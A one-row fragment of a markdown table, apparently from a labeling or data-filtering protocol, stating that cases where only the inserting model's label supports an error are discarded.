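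| Only the inserting model's label supports the error | Discard | Discard |
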